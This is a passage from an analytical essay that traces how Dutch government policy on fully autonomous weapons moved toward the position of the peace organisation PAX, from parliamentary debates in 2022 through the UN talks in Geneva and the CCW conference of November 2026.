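By the next committee debate, on 5 October 2022, the government had changed its policy to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and members now debated how to achieve one. Van Dijk, who also spoke for the PvdA, began with an article in that day's *Volkskrant* by Daan Kayser and Jip van Dort of PAX. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), he read out their warning that armies were giving weapons ever more autonomy, said he completely agreed and asked the ministers to respond. He also took up their point that a country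 such as Russia could veto any agreement in the CCW, and asked whether the Netherlands should then start an initiative outside it.

This is the clearest case of PAX supplying a member's argument, but Van Dijk already agreed with PAX, and the article gave him material for his case. Van Dort had also been a policy adviser to the SP's parliamentary group before joining PAX. Van Dijk cited the Red Cross for the demand that autonomous weapons must never target people.

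Belhaj also wanted a parallel process with willing countries. Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrat CDA would accept a treaty only if NATO took part. Peter Valstar of the VVD asked what had become of Van Wijngaarden's motion, and wanted ministers to promise to consult the House again before speaking out for a ban. He also insisted on verification that would bind possible opponents.

Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra said he greatly valued the contribution of PAX, the Red Cross and others, and that the government ultimately wanted the same result. But it had deliberately chosen to work through the CCW and the UN. In his view, a ban made sense only if nearly every country signed it and others could check that they complied. Belhaj answered that the CCW had had years to prove itself and had failed.

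Both sides drew on the treaty against cluster munitions. Belhaj argued in her written answers that such treaties stigmatise a weapon and so influence even countries that do not sign. Boswijk said in 2021 that the countries that make and use cluster bombs had stayed out, so the treaty changed little. Stigma may work less well for autonomous weapons, because outsiders can't easily see whether a person approved an attack. Belhaj herself described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as a weapon from which the human step can easily be removed. This difficulty makes Hoekstra's demand for verification reasonable, but the demand is just as hard to meet inside the CCW as outside it.

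Van Dijk asked whether he needed to table a motion, and Hoekstra replied that motions were seldom necessary. On 22 December 2022, Van Dijk and Alexander Hammelburg of D66 tabled a motion asking the government to seek a ban treaty with like-minded states. The ministers advised against the motion, and the House rejected it.

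## How far has the government moved toward PAX's position?

At the end of 2021 the Dutch government still thought existing law was enough to deal with autonomous weapons. Six months later it supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons and further rules for other autonomous weapons, which is broadly what PAX wanted. But it has never settled which weapons the ban should cover, and it rejected PAX's advice to leave the CCW if the talks there failed.

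*Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021) records the government's old position. Derk Boswijk asked whether the government agreed with the ICRC that the world needed new binding rules. Defence Minister Henk Kamp answered on 10 December 2021 that existing law was adequate for the time being. He saw little point in calling for new rules yet, and gave his reasons in the House debate three days later.

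Kamp also repeated that the government rejected fully autonomous weapons, but he now defined them as weapons not under meaningful human control. In 2016 the ministers had meant weapons that would run the whole targeting process by themselves. Under Kamp's definition a much simpler weapon could qualify, so what the government rejected depended on what counted as meaningful human control. He added that the government would reconsider its position in light of advice he had received two days earlier.

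### Why the advisers changed their recommendation

In June 2020, the government asked for an update of the 2015 advice. The new report did not find that the law had changed. AIV/CAVV still held that nobody could lawfully use a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon cannot apply the laws of war by itself.

The advisers thought circumstances had changed. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea were all developing autonomous weapons, and armies were deploying partially autonomous ones in rapidly growing numbers. Private companies had increasing influence over technical standards. Some states and armed groups might abuse the technology. The CCW's parties had endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, but the advisers found these too vague to regulate anything.

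AIV/CAVV therefore urged the government to seek an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, for example in a new CCW protocol, and further regulation of partially autonomous weapons. They described this mainly as spelling out existing law. PAX had argued in 2015 that a treaty was useful for that purpose, and AIV/CAVV now cited PAX's view that the existing rules were too general for new weapons.

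The advisers also wanted the Netherlands to invest in partially autonomous weapons and develop them with its allies. They gave the example of defending against a hypersonic missile, which arrives too fast for a person to react. They wrote that international consensus had become less likely since 2015, yet the protocol they suggested would need the consent of every CCW party.

A bigger problem is that they drew the line around fully autonomous weapons in two different places. They dropped the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and adopted a scale of five levels:

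1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The weapon suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The weapon selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. The weapon selects and attacks, while a human can still abort.
5. The weapon selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The advisers called weapons at level five fully autonomous and incompatible with the laws of war. They listed the Harpy as partially autonomous, and so as a weapon that armies may use under meaningful human control, although it seems to belong at level five because nobody can stop it after launch. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would cover much of what PAX had objected to since 2015 if it followed the advisers' scale, but hardly any weapon in service if it followed their examples.

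### The letter of June 2022

Foreign Minister Wopke Hoekstra and Defence Minister Kajsa Ollongren, Kamp's successor, replied to the advisers on 17 June 2022. They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify existing law without taking a position on a ban (Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2022). It now adopted "in full" the advice to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons. This placed it among the states that want to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate other autonomous weapons. PAX was closer to another group, which the ministers described as wanting to ban a large number of autonomous weapons.

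The government had rejected fully autonomous weapons since 2016, so its view of the weapons changed less than its willingness to ban them by treaty. The ministers also set conditions for a ban. The definition had to be precise, because a broad one might outlaw the Goalkeeper and Patriot systems, which they considered vital to national security, and a very narrow one would have no practical effect. All states actively developing autonomous weapons should join the ban. The Dutch forces also had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an opponent might use.

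*Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* sets out PAX's treaty proposal. PAX uploaded the briefing in June 2023 but must have written it before the CCW conference of December 2021, because the text describes the conference as still to come. The briefing is therefore not a reply to the ministers' letter, though it covers the same questions.

| Question | PAX's proposal | Government policy of June 2022 |
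|---|---|---|
| Which weapons to ban | Those that nobody can use with meaningful human control | Fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that nobody can use lawfully |
| Weapons that target people | A separate ban | No separate ban |
| Duties for permitted weapons | Treaty rules on human decisions, design and operation | Further rules to preserve human judgement, depending on the situation |
| Definitions | The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and a sharper one of "fully autonomous" | No fixed definition of meaningful human control |
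| If the CCW fails | Start another process with like-minded states | Keep working in the CCW |

The government's ban is nearly circular, though it looks similar to PAX's. A treaty that prohibits weapons that are already unlawful settles little unless it also specifies which weapons they are. PAX gave at least one example, a weapon that uses machine learning to change its own critical parameters during an attack. PAX also considered the existing Dutch description of fully autonomous weapons too narrow. The ministers acknowledged the risk of defining these weapons too narrowly but did not offer a better definition.

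The worry about the Goalkeeper and the Patriot is reasonable but not a strong objection to PAX's proposal. The proposed treaty would cover both, because it applies to every weapon whose sensors determine the specific target, place and time of an attack. It would still permit them as long as their crews had meaningful control. PAX said in 2015 that it did not want to scrap defensive systems of this kind.

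PAX also criticised the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon for including the condition that a human can no longer stop the attack. It argued that the ability to intervene is one way of keeping control, so it belongs in a treaty's requirements, not in its definition. Under the Dutch definition, rules for autonomous weapons would not apply to a weapon that crews can switch off.

The government remains far from PAX's position on weapons that target people. PAX wanted to ban any autonomous weapon whose "target profile", the set of features its sensors search for, describes people. It argued that such weapons reduce people to ones and zeros and violate human dignity. The ministers proposed nothing comparable and noted only that the European Defence Fund does not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no room for meaningful human control over attacks on humans. PAX's ban would stop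 a weapon that searches for people in uniform but not one that searches for tanks, although the tank's crew would die too. The ban therefore covers only part of PAX's original objection to letting machines decide to kill.

The two sides came closest on requirements for permitted weapons. PAX listed three kinds. People must understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to decide. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, give its operator usable information and perhaps allow the operator to intervene. Its users must limit the types of target, the area and the duration. The ministers accepted most of the same criteria as a good basis for regulation. Both sides wrote that an attack at sea may need less control than one in a city, but neither gave figures.

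The ministers gave this variation between situations as their reason for not defining meaningful human control at all. It is a good reason not to set the same limit in minutes or square kilometres for every weapon, but a government can still say what people must be able to know or do in every case, as PAX did.

The government also accepted only part of the advice on weapons reviews. The Netherlands would keep encouraging other states to conduct them, but would not insist on national legislation or on publishing every result in full, because of state security and commercial confidentiality. This only partly addresses PAX's earlier complaint about secret reviews.

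### Staying with the major powers

PAX preferred to have as many states as possible in the negotiations, but not if that meant a weak treaty or none. It argued that a group of willing states should go ahead without the others if necessary, as with landmines and cluster munitions, because more states often join later.

Hoekstra and Ollongren knew this argument and rejected it. The major military powers had little interest in starting a process outside the CCW, and the ministers thought it highly doubtful that a treaty without those powers could work. All the relevant states took part in the CCW. The ministers also believed it had shown that progress was possible, and they saw the 2019 principles, which the advisers had just called insufficient, as its most tangible result.

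More recent events have strengthened the government's side of this argument. Al-Monitor (2026) noted that several European countries had withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. This suggests that states that renounce a weapon may change their minds when a hostile neighbour has not renounced it. But this doesn't help the government obtain a ban in the CCW, where Russia has a veto.

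### PAX changes its view of control

PAX had also changed its position. In 2016 it had insisted on human control at the moment of selection and attack. In the later briefing it asked for control over the *effects* of an attack on the target and its surroundings. It said users must be able to estimate those effects and make a considered decision about whether they are legally and ethically acceptable. PAX now accepted that decisions made throughout the targeting process, and even during a weapon's design, can contribute to this control.

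In 2016, PAX would have banned the weapon that hunts tanks. Under the newer standard, a commander might have enough control over it if it searches a small, empty area for a few minutes, because the effects are fairly easy to foresee. The same weapon would not meet the standard if it searched for hours near villages. The advisers' reasoning in 2015 leads to a similar conclusion.

PAX did not present this as a change of mind and still cited its 2016 criticism. There is also some continuity, since it held that no single measure, such as a limit on time or area, is enough. But PAX now treated the ability to intervene after activation as a possible safeguard instead of a requirement.

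The new standard also improved PAX's criticism of the wider loop. The Dutch definition specifies that people exercise control during the targeting process, but not what they must control. A commander could take part at every stage and still have little idea what the weapon will hit. PAX's standard would rule that out. As a starting point, PAX recommended a 2020 report in which the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called for "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects. The Dutch government had helped fund the report, and the ministers cited it in 2022.

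### From The Hague to the chair in Geneva

The 2022 letter remained the basis of Dutch policy, according to the government's 2024 submission to the UN, *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*. The government worked separately on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons.

The general line started with a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands held in The Hague in early 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) reports that 61 countries signed a "Blueprint for Action" on matters such as reliability, traceability and human involvement at a second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. It adds that a commission launched by the Dutch foreign minister published its recommendations a year later, and that Spain was to host a third summit in February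 2026.

The Netherlands and South Korea also wrote the first UN resolution on military AI, which went before the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024 and was adopted on 6 November, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024). A second resolution, in 2025, called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. This work gave the Netherlands a prominent role, but the Blueprint is not binding, and the government treats military AI as separate from the talks on banning or regulating autonomous weapons.

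Those talks continued in the GGE, which the Netherlands chaired from 2024 to 2026, with its disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, leading the meetings. The Government of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C*, a statement to the same UN committee, quotes the group's mandate, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States could therefore discuss the contents of a treaty without promising to conclude one.

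In den Bosch defended this approach at a 2024 conference in Vienna. In the Government of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he reminded delegates that the important actors were taking part in the GGE and said the group could not "work miracles". That year he also proposed a "rolling text", a draft that the group revised from session to session.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS describes an autonomous weapon by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description is closer to the ICRC definition that PAX had recommended than to the Dutch one. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", where PAX would have written "meaningful human control".

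PAX's view of the draft was mixed. Its staff member Roos Boer, speaking for the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Geneva on 3 September 2025, welcomed the provisions on predictability and on limits to targets, duration and area, and wanted states to develop them into binding rules. PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025) reproduces the speech.

Boer regretted that states had removed from the draft the general prohibition on weapons without meaningful human control. The draft also now tied human control more narrowly to obeying the existing laws of war. Boer answered that control also mattered for ethical reasons, and that a treaty should set limits regardless of what current law requires. The draft would only limit machine learning during target selection and attack, while PAX's proposal would have banned it. Boer again asked for a ban on weapons that target people.

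The loss of the prohibition was also a setback for Dutch policy, since the government had supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons for three years. The loss doesn't show that the government had changed its mind, because the Dutch chair needed the consent of 128 states and couldn't simply write his own country's position into the draft.

### The agreement of September 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Al-Monitor, In den Bosch told reporters in March 2026 that states would realistically miss this deadline and that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on. PAX was in Geneva the same week. In PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death*, Boer called for an international ban on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

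Support for negotiations was growing, and by August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In the last week of talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and praised its combination of prohibitions and regulations.

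The group reached consensus on a non-binding text in early September. According to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), the Dutch government welcomed it as a significant breakthrough, and diplomats and arms control experts regarded it as the most substantial progress in more than ten years. Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks and favours a treaty, later called the text heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia. Both descriptions can be right, since states had an agreed text to negotiate from for the first time but had accepted weaker wording to get it.

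### The conference of November 2026

The next step was to decide what to do with the text. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's Review Conference, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

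The conference opened on 16 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Nieuws.nl's *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the majority gave way during the final night. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., delegates saw a version that left open whether the instrument would be binding, but still promised to "negotiate" one with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States now have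 two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and its legal force is undecided.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, because it asks for an instrument, not just elements of one. But any state can still block the result, or agree to it only as a political declaration.

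It is unclear whether the Netherlands backed a binding treaty at the conference, as Løvold, Ziegler and Nieuws.nl do not say. Its 2022 policy would have allowed it to, since the ministers had named a CCW protocol as a suitable place for the ban. But it was not one of the seven states behind the October proposal, although Belgium was and the Netherlands' term as chair had ended. In December 2025, the Dutch ministers had stressed in a letter that any new mandate should include states that develop or use these weapons. That priority favours a text that Russia and the United States can accept, and the Netherlands, like every other party, accepted the final text.

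PAX's opinion of the Dutch role is also unclear. In its earlier briefing, it praised the Netherlands as one of the first countries to adopt a national policy and to make meaningful human control central to it. In the September 2025 speech, Boer criticised the draft but not the Dutch chair. In March 2026, PAX mentioned that the Netherlands was chairing the talks but neither praised nor criticised how it did so.
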